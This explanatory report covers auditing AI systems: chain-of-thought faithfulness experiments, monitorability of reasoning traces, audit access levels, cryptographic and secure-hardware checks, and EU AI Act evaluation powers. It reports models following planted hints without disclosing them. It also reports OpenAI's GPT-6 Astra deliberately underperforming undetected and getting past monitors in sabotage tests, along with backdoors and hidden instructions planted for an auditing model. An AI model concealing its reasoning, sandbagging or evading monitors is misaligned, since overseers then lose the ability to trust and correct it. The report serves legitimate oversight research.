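In the book-summarising system, the recorded tree of subtasks is the process that produced the final summary. The program gives the root task about three summaries and nothing else, so everything in the final summary comes from those summaries or from the model itself. The record shows which answers went into each step, but not what happened inside the model during the step. For example, when the book model called "you-know-who" Voldemort, the name came from its training, and the tree didn't record that.

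In a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, the model writes its steps and its answer in one context. It has access to the whole question and any hints in it, so the answer doesn't have to depend on the steps. Many agents delegate subtasks to separate model calls, but the model that combines the results can also read the source, so the list of subtasks may leave out part of what the answer is based on.

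### Chain of thought against separate subquestions

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether separate contexts make a difference. The researchers used an Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

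The model answered questions in three ways. With chain of thought, it reasoned step by step. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote and answered subquestions in one context. With factored decomposition, it wrote the subquestions first, then answered them in new contexts that didn't contain the original question. In one of these contexts, it received only "When was the band Paramore formed?" and answered "2004". After answering the subquestions, it received the original question again, with the subquestions and their answers, and chose an option.

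Nobody could observe the model's real reasoning, so the researchers looked for signs that the written reasoning mattered:

- Truncation: they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. The score is higher if the model needed more of its reasoning to reach its original answer.
- Corruption: they had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite the steps after it. They then counted how often the final answer changed.
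- Biasing context: they added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, or arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right option was always A. The reasoning samples they read never mentioned these influences, so a loss of accuracy indicated that something unstated had affected the answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
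|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy lost when the examples' answer was always A | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | None (rose 2.1) |

Factored decomposition, which handles each subtask in a separate context, gave the best result on every test of faithfulness but was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the accuracy gained from chain of thought.

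The tests give conflicting results for subquestions answered in a single context. The final answers depended more on the written steps than answers from ordinary chain of thought did, but a wrong suggestion from the user also harmed them more. Both can be true because a suggestion can distort the steps themselves, so an answer may follow from the written steps even though the user's opinion determined those steps.

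Factored decomposition reduced this problem but did not remove it, because the model still saw the suggestion when it chose the subquestions and combined their answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate that over two thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the final answer. If that share holds for factored decomposition, the final answer changed only about half as often as it should have.

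Isolation can also hide information that a subtask needs. In another test, users described their views before asking a question, and the model agreed with them less often under factored decomposition. The researchers did not count this as greater faithfulness, because the model had probably failed to mention the users' views in its subquestions.

### Editing the record in newer models

The 2023 experiment covers only one model, now several generations old. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on 12 open models without using separate contexts. They instead chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate answers into the final one. In chemistry grading, for example, the model marks each point on a checklist as present or absent in a student's answer, and the grade is the sum of the points' weights.

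This allows an exact test. If someone changes one checklist entry, there is only one grade that follows. The researchers first checked whether the model's final answer matched its own record. They then edited the record, ran the model again, and checked whether the new answer matched the edited version. The results for the two largest models were:

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B: matched before the edit | Llama 3.1 70B: matched before and after | Qwen3 235B: matched before the edit | Qwen3 235B: matched before and after |
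|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 70% | 64% | 83% | 70% |
| Fact-checking from yes/no subquestions | 81% | 59% | 45% | 10% |
| Checking statements against a table | 47% | 35% | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting a program's output | 60% | 43% | 74% | 16% |

The last row shows why agreement between a record and an answer is weak evidence that the record produced the answer. Qwen's prediction usually matched its written trace of the program, but when the trace was edited, the prediction rarely changed to match it. Somov and colleagues conclude that capable models can work out the result directly from the program's code, which was still in the prompt. This is less of a problem in grading, because the model needs the checklist to calculate the grade.

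Telling the models to treat the edited record as authoritative had small and inconsistent effects. Having the model pass its record to a program that applied the rule helped more. On the fact-checking task, this reduced the gap between the two measures to 3 percentage points or less in all eight models tested. Part of the gap had come from models applying the rule badly, and a program applies it correctly every time. An auditor should therefore prefer a program for the combining step wherever a fixed rule exists, though some tasks, such as summarizing a book, have no such rule.

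The researchers switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode, so these results don't show how well reasoning models follow an edited record.

### What reasoning models disclose

Most tests of reasoning models plant a hint and check whether the trace mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Exame also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object to such tests because a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it. They add that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that such tests classed as unfaithful were faithful by other measures.

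Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They chose difficult science questions that each model could usually answer and added a hint pointing to a wrong option. A simple hint gave the option's letter in a tag next to the question. A complex hint gave a calculation, such as adding the alphabet positions of X and D, counted from zero, and taking the remainder after division by 4. The sum is 23 + 3 = 26, and the remainder is 2, which is the position of C when counting from zero.

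All 11 models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without disclosing it. GPT-5.5 had the largest difference: it chose the planted answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 3 points. With complex hints, this difference fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always wrote out the calculation.

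The likely reason is that a model has to write down a calculation it can't complete internally. Models differ in how much they can calculate internally. When the hint required multiplying large numbers, written steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy at decoding it by 44 to 56 points but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A written trace can therefore be necessary for one model and optional for another. Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually wrote out their use of complex hints even when they didn't have to. They warn that models might stop doing this if training rewards them for getting past a monitor.

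*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found that all 15 open models tested disclosed a preference cue less often when it was implicit or arrived through a tool. This is a problem when checking agents, because they get much of their information from tools.

An auditor also cannot infer from a correct answer that the reasoning was faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between faithfulness and correctness across models and datasets. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model may keep writing steps long after its answer is fixed.

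### OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra

Developers also read traces to catch misconduct. Monitorability is how well someone can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. A trace can help with this even if it doesn't fully explain how the model reached its answer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks.

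These are OpenAI's own findings, mostly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. In a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. OpenAI also claims that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and says it has seen no sign of hidden messages in Astra's traces.

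Astra's design may contribute. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, from Understanding AI, explains that a change in architecture lets the model do more processing before it writes each word or part of a word, so it may need to write less. Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported OpenAI research on two indirect measures: how well models solve tasks without writing steps, and how well they control what they write. They call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

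Exame reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which is outside OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records from a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. A plausible explanation in the chain of thought may have made the violations look acceptable, but nobody has established the cause. OpenAI's published account doesn't include the number of records. Other studies have found cases where reading the chain of thought helped.

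Training may reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model for traces that carry more information about its output. This made traces more consistent with the outputs and improved monitoring in models whose traces had become less informative. But a trace can predict an answer without producing it, so an auditor would still need to intervene on the steps to check whether they produced the answer.

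### Altering one sub-answer

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the final summary of a novel depends on the three summaries below it. In those summaries, the duke poisons his brother. She replaces the duke with the steward wherever the summaries identify the poisoner, changes nothing else, and runs the composition task again.

A single run isn't enough, because the model's output varies. The edit can also have an effect that has nothing to do with its content. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change a model's behaviour, which makes the answer look more dependent on the reasoning than it is. The auditor therefore needs runs with the original summaries and runs with harmless rewording. She can also remove the poisoner's identity altogether. With 20 runs of each version, she might get these invented results:

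| Summaries supplied | Final summary blames the duke | Blames the steward | Blames nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Reworded, with the same facts | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Steward in place of the duke | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Poisoner's identity removed | 4 | 0 | 16 |

Changing the poisoner changes most of the final summaries, while rewording makes little difference. So the poisoner's identity in the final summary usually comes from the summaries below it. In the three runs where the final summary still names the duke, the answer came from something else. The model may have guessed from a remaining clue, such as the duke's flight from the city, or the novel may have been in its training data.

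A model's prior knowledge makes it hard to tell whether its answer about a famous book came from the recorded summaries. In *Hamlet*, Claudius poisons his brother, and a model may write "Claudius" even if every summary it receives names Polonius as the killer. This would show that the model can override the summaries, but not that it ignored them in the original run, when they agreed with its prior knowledge. Its written reasoning may not reveal whether it used them either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) studied conflicts between supplied information and models' prior knowledge. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question, its two explanations were almost as similar as when it gave the same answer twice.

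Renaming the characters is an unreliable remedy, as the Voldemort example shows. A novel published after the model's training data ends is a better choice. If the auditor has to use a famous book, she can ask the model for a summary from the title alone and then test only the details it gets wrong or leaves out.

### Withholding the source and rerunning subtasks

Some systems give the combining model source material as well as the sub-answers, as Ou and Lapata did with passages from the source. An auditor can remove this material and rerun the composition task. If an important claim disappears from the answer, the model probably took it from the source, so whoever approved the sub-answers had not checked it. If the claim remains, the sub-answers were enough to produce it, although the model may have used the source the first time.

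She should also run the task without the sub-answers, since a model may ignore them and solve the task from scratch. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave a small model four candidate solutions to competition mathematics problems and asked for a final answer. When all four candidates were wrong, the model was still right 15.5% of the time. The same model got 27.7% right when it saw only the problem, so the 15.5% is not evidence that it used the flawed candidates skilfully. When at least two candidates were right, it scored 88.7% with the candidates and 59.7% without them. The comparison shows whether the candidates helped on average, but not how the model reached any particular answer.

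The remaining test is to rerun a subtask in a fresh context. Suppose a user suggests that Paramore formed before The Shins, and the model's trace says Paramore formed in 1994. If the model answers 2004 whenever it is asked only when Paramore formed, something in the longer context probably changed its answer. In a book tree, the auditor can rerun a leaf task without the earlier summaries to find out whether they led the model to confuse two characters.

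A different answer doesn't always mean there is a fault, because the model may have needed the earlier summaries to identify who "he" is. In that case, the auditor has to add that information to the subtask and run it again.

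## What an audit without access to internals cannot establish

An auditor with black-box access can send a model inputs and see its outputs, which is enough to give it subtasks and judge the answers. She may need more access to examine subtasks that the model sets itself, since hosted services often show only a summary of the reasoning trace. In either case, good answers leave several things about the model unknown.

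An auditor's results apply to the model she tested, and customers may be using a different one. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, point out that a provider can save money by serving a cheaper model under the name of the one a customer requested. They add that this is hard to detect from final answers alone, because related models often give similar answers. An honest provider may also update its model after the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

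The model may also fail on tasks outside the auditor's sample. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that black-box tests are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it.

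Some models can deliberately underperform on tests, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's output on those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

An auditor also can't tell from good answers what the developer trained the model on. The EU requires a public summary of this material, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that regulators wrote to more than 30 companies in August 2026 because the companies had not published a detailed one. An auditor checking a model that summarises novels would want to know whether the test books were in the training data.

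### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access, which allow different tests:

| Access | What the auditor can do | Tests this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | Test sets and attempts to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
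| De facto white-box | Run any process on the model without being able to copy its weights | Attacks guided by gradients, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Do all of this and copy the weights | The same tests |
| Outside-the-box | Read documents, training data, source code or internal test results | Checks of the data and of how the developer built the model |

Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in the input or the weights, so an attacker can use them to find harmful inputs faster than by trial and error. Fine-tuning, or training the model further, can reveal abilities the model doesn't normally show.

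Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels. An auditor can have a full copy of the weights without knowing anything about the training data, or read every training document without ever running the model.

An auditor can check subtasks with only black-box access if she writes them herself and sends each one in a separate call. To check the model's own subtasks, she needs its reasoning trace or the records of its calls, and the provider has to agree to disclose them.

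### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't study the parts of a system separately. Suppose she asks for instructions for making a poison and the system refuses. The model itself may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter. An auditor with deeper access can switch the filter off and ask again.

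An auditor with access to a model's internals can draw stronger conclusions from failed attacks. Withstanding attacks designed with full knowledge of the model's gradients is better evidence of robustness than withstanding a few hundred handwritten prompts. If she also has access to the training data and methods, she can look for the cause of a problem and test whether the developer has fixed it.

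Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope. They argue that a model may behave differently in each setting where a company deploys it, and that outside tests can't cover every setting. An evaluator who examines the internals may find a dangerous ability before it appears in any setting. They also point out that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires audits of very large online platforms, with access to source code and all relevant data.

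Access to internals makes it possible to discover a dangerous ability in a model but doesn't guarantee it. Tlaie and Farrell acknowledge that even developers have limited insight into how their models work, so an outside auditor may have the weights and still fail to recognise such an ability.

### The case against it

The most serious objection to giving auditors access to a model's internals is the risk of theft. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights, and whoever has it can run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring, so an audit meant to reduce the danger from a model could increase it. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken intellectual property related to AI research from at least two leading companies, and think there have probably been more cases.

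Every outside evaluator adds people and computers that an attacker can target. Tlaie and Farrell describe threats ranging from an evaluator who carelessly stores a password to a government that breaks into the evaluation system to steal weights. They also list an attacker who learns about a model by querying it systematically, so even black-box access carries some risk.

Providers also have trade secrets, such as training methods and the choice of data, that are useful even without the weights. An auditor who works for several companies could pass on what she learns, even unintentionally. Some training data, such as medical records, contains information about people who never agreed to an audit.

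Providers can also argue that outside testing already measures what matters to users. In 2021, while lobbying the EU on the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways than source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box access, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit and leaving open when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests examine actual behaviour, work on any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also describes their results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but that holds only if the auditor tests the same system customers use and it behaves the same way for both.

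### Arrangements that could satisfy both sides

Most of the tests that Casper and colleagues want don't require the auditor to have a copy of the weights. With de facto white-box access, the weights stay on computers that the provider controls, and the auditor sends her tests there. This makes the weights harder to steal, and she can still fine-tune the model and study its internal mechanisms.

Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and contracts could make them liable for leaks. The company could also divide sensitive material among them so that no auditor sees all of it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar measures for a company's own auditors, including access that expires after a set time.

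The auditor needs protection too, because a provider that can watch her tests can train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that stop the provider from observing or influencing the tests and stop the auditor from taking anything out. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out software for evaluations that protect both sides, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

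Tlaie and Farrell prefer inspections at the provider's premises. They expect governments to resist foreign inspectors for fear of espionage, so they also recommend technical protections for remote work. These arrangements protect weights better than they protect trade secrets, because an auditor can't assess a training method without learning something about it.

### Proofs about hidden weights and data

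Cryptography can answer some questions without showing the auditor anything secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data that went into it. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, used such proofs in a system called ZKAudit, which works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to each item of its training data. A commitment is a kind of fingerprint: it doesn't reveal the item, but the provider can't change the item later without a mismatch.
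2. The provider trains the model and publishes a commitment to the finished weights, with proofs that the training steps turned the committed data into those weights.
3. An outsider chooses a calculation to run on the data and weights, such as a search for a copyrighted picture.
4. The provider runs it and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

If the search finds nothing, the outsider knows that the picture she specified was not in the data that produced these weights. She doesn't have to trust the provider or hire anyone to look at the data. But the result covers only what was searched for, so a search for exact copies would miss a cropped version.

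The method doesn't protect against someone who tampers with the data before the provider commits to it. It also reveals the model's architecture, which some providers keep secret. The proofs of training don't show which model serves customers. To show that, the provider would need a further proof for each answer that it came from the committed weights.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that an audit can cost as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. They estimate that an older technique, in which several parties compute jointly on hidden data, could cost $450,000 in data transfer alone to train an eight-layer network.

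The proofs take much longer to produce than to check. For one training step on one image, producing the proof took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking it took about 10 milliseconds. Even at 47.5 seconds each, proving a million such steps one after another would take about 550 days, though a provider could produce many proofs at once.

These prices come from models far smaller than the language models companies sell in 2026. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell still considered it an open question whether proofs of this kind could work for the most advanced models. The $10 and $108 figures are therefore a poor guide to the cost of auditing such a model.

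### An auditing model inside secure hardware

Many questions about a system are too vague for a mathematical proof, such as whether a company's private code does what the company's report describes. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposes having a language model read the code and answer an auditor's questions without showing the auditor the code.

The auditing program runs in secure hardware, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The hardware also issues a signed statement identifying the program. The owner of the code first commits to every file. The outsider's model then splits the requirement being checked into simple questions, choosing each one after seeing the answer to the last. The auditing program searches the files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

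These limits keep the outsider from extracting the code. One of four possible replies carries at most 2 bits of information, so a session of 40 questions reveals no more than

40 × log₂(4) = 80 bits.

A 256-bit password wouldn't fit into the answers from one session. But each further session could carry up to 80 more bits, so the owner also has to limit the number of sessions.

The audit gives the outsider signed evidence that a known program read particular files and gave particular answers. This doesn't show that the answers are right, because a language model can misread code. The outsider sees no explanation of the answers, and only the owner can decrypt the detailed record. The evidence also doesn't show that the owner submitted all the relevant files or uses them in its product.

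The owner could also hide instructions in the files that tell the auditing model to ignore errors. Rowstron doesn't claim to prevent this. The record commits the owner to the files that the model read, so the instructions could be discovered later, for example in court.

Rowstron tried the method on the code of 21 published computer science papers, asking about five properties of each. He reports that the system could tell the right code from code he had deliberately mismatched. The code was already public, but he treated it as private.

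The prototype can use a small model that runs entirely inside the secure hardware, or send material to a more capable model outside it. The outside model gives better analysis, but the company that runs it sees some of the private code. Rowstron expects newer secure chips to remove this trade-off by running the more capable model inside.

### Testing for a substituted model

In October 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues published a test of whether a service uses the model it claims to use. The test relies on the reasoning summaries that some services show with their answers.

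During a set-up stage, a trusted auditor gets access to each model that the provider offers. For each one, she secretly selects a set of words and word pieces, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in its summaries. Later, she counts how many appear in a summary that a customer received and calculates

score = (count − average count) / standard deviation,

using the average and standard deviation from earlier summaries by the claimed model. Suppose its summaries of a certain length contain 90 of the secret tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with only 58 scores −4, so it probably came from another model.

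The test reliably detected substitutions between model families and between sizes within a family, with few false alarms. It became less reliable when the researchers had another model rewrite the summaries or tried to forge the pattern.

A good score shows that the summary fits the claimed model. If the provider generates answers and summaries separately, the answer may still have come from a cheaper model. The test also defines a model only by its family and size. It isn't designed to detect whether, since the audit, the provider has retrained the model without changing its size or removed its safety training.

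This method needs the provider's cooperation at the start, so it doesn't suit an auditor who has only black-box access throughout. Once the set-up is complete, an auditor no longer needs access to internals.

### Encrypted checks of agents' actions

An audit can also expose a customer's private data to the auditor. Suppose an office agent is allowed to read a company's internal prices but must send a client only the public quotation. To judge whether an email is safe to send, an outside auditor would need to see the agent's instructions, the recipient, the message and where its contents came from. That information could include the internal prices.

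*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A program that the customer trusts turns the proposed action and its context into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The auditor's server compares this list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted similarity scores. The customer's program decrypts the scores and blocks the action if it is too similar to an unsafe example. Before allowing an action, the program also confirms that the agent hasn't changed the action since the check.

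The system reached an F1 score of 0.84 on 1,252 proposed actions. A checker with that score might catch 84 of 100 unsafe actions and wrongly block 16 safe ones. Encryption changed none of the decisions in Luo and colleagues' 760 comparisons, and a typical calculation took 0.176 seconds.

The method lets a customer use an outside auditor without giving that auditor readable data, but it depends on the auditor's server performing the agreed calculation. It reveals nothing about the agent's model and doesn't prove to an outsider that the agent is safe.

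| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | The committed weights came from the committed data, and an agreed calculation on them gave a certain result | Whether someone tampered with the data first |
| Agentic Witnessing | A known program read certain files and gave certain answers | Whether the answers are right and the files complete |
| Test for a substituted model | A reasoning summary fits the claimed model | Which model wrote the answer |
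| Encrypted checks of actions | An action's similarity to known unsafe ones, without showing the auditor the customer's data | Whether an unsafe action of a new kind would pass |

### Combining these methods with subtask checks

These methods provide almost no evidence about the quality of a model's work. A proof can show that a particular model wrote a novel summary in which the brother poisons the duke, but someone has to compare the summary with the novel to see that this is wrong. Subtask checks can catch that error but can't identify the model, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

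Suppose a company sells book summaries and keeps its model private. It publishes a commitment to the weights. Every summary in the tree comes with a zero-knowledge proof, or a signed statement from secure hardware, that those weights produced it from a particular input. People judge a random sample of 59 summaries against their inputs. If all 59 pass and the judges recognise every fault, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the summaries this model writes for such books are faulty.

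Customers could find out whether they get the audited model by checking that their own summaries carry the same commitment. With their permission, the auditor could draw her sample from summaries they had already received. The model would have written those summaries before she chose which ones to check, so it could not have behaved well only for her.

The evidence would also cover the inputs, including whether the model was given only the three summaries below the final one when writing it, or part of the book as well. To find out whether the model used those summaries, the auditor would still have to edit them and rerun the task.

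An auditing model in secure hardware could examine the private program that splits the books and answer questions such as "Does every paragraph go into some chunk?" with "true" or "false". If ZKAudit's proofs of training become affordable for large models, they could show whether a test novel was in the training data.

None of these checks would reveal a backdoor that the sample never triggers. An effective search for one requires the deeper access that Casper and colleagues recommend, and even then the search may miss it.

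### What EU law allows regulators to demand

Until August 2026, European regulators depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had not given it access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. When a journalist asked how the Commission would protect such access, its spokesperson gave no specifics.

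The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the office may evaluate a model when the information it has received is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or when it is investigating a risk that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may request access through an API, the interface for querying a model from a program, or by other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and a provider that refuses access faces a fine.

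A regulation that the Commission adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), gives more detail. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and it can include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

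The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This addresses the worry that a provider could learn the tests. The experts must keep what they see confidential and follow security procedures.

These rules settle much of the dispute over access in favour of Casper and colleagues, but only for the Commission and the experts it appoints. They give independent researchers and customers no right to inspect a model's internals.

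The AI Office began with written requests for information, sending the first formal ones in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives the 29th. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

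Many leading developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code requires them to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Developers can decide whether employees or outsiders do the assessment. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

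### Levels of assurance and embedded evaluators

An audit report should make clear how much the auditors' access allowed them to find out. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for this purpose. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Main access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | API access to several versions of a model, its reasoning traces and a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
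| 2 | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud and problems in systems the auditors didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | White-box access to all models, training data and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks down to the hardware, and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

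They recommend level 1 as the minimum for the most capable systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 includes confirming that customers get the audited model. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

Subtask checks would fit into level 1, where auditors rely heavily on the company's own statements. Good results wouldn't raise an audit to a higher level, because the levels also depend on what the auditors know about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", which means judging a whole system or company by one part. For example, if a company protects its public interface well but stores its weights carelessly, an audit of the interface would underestimate the risk of theft, even if every test was accurate.

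Regulators are also considering evaluators who work inside a company for longer periods. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluation" in January 2027. Embedded evaluators are independent of the provider but have access similar to an employee's, including to internal models, documents and staff. The office asks how long they should stay, whether they should see training data and records of incidents, and when a provider may delay or censor their reports.

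Article 92, the Commission's rules on evaluations, and the call for participants don't mention evidence from subtasks, and Brundage and colleagues don't include it among the methods they list for their four levels. Article 92 doesn't prescribe particular tests, so an expert appointed by the Commission could include subtask checks in an evaluation. But a provider can't point to any rule that counts passing them as compliance.
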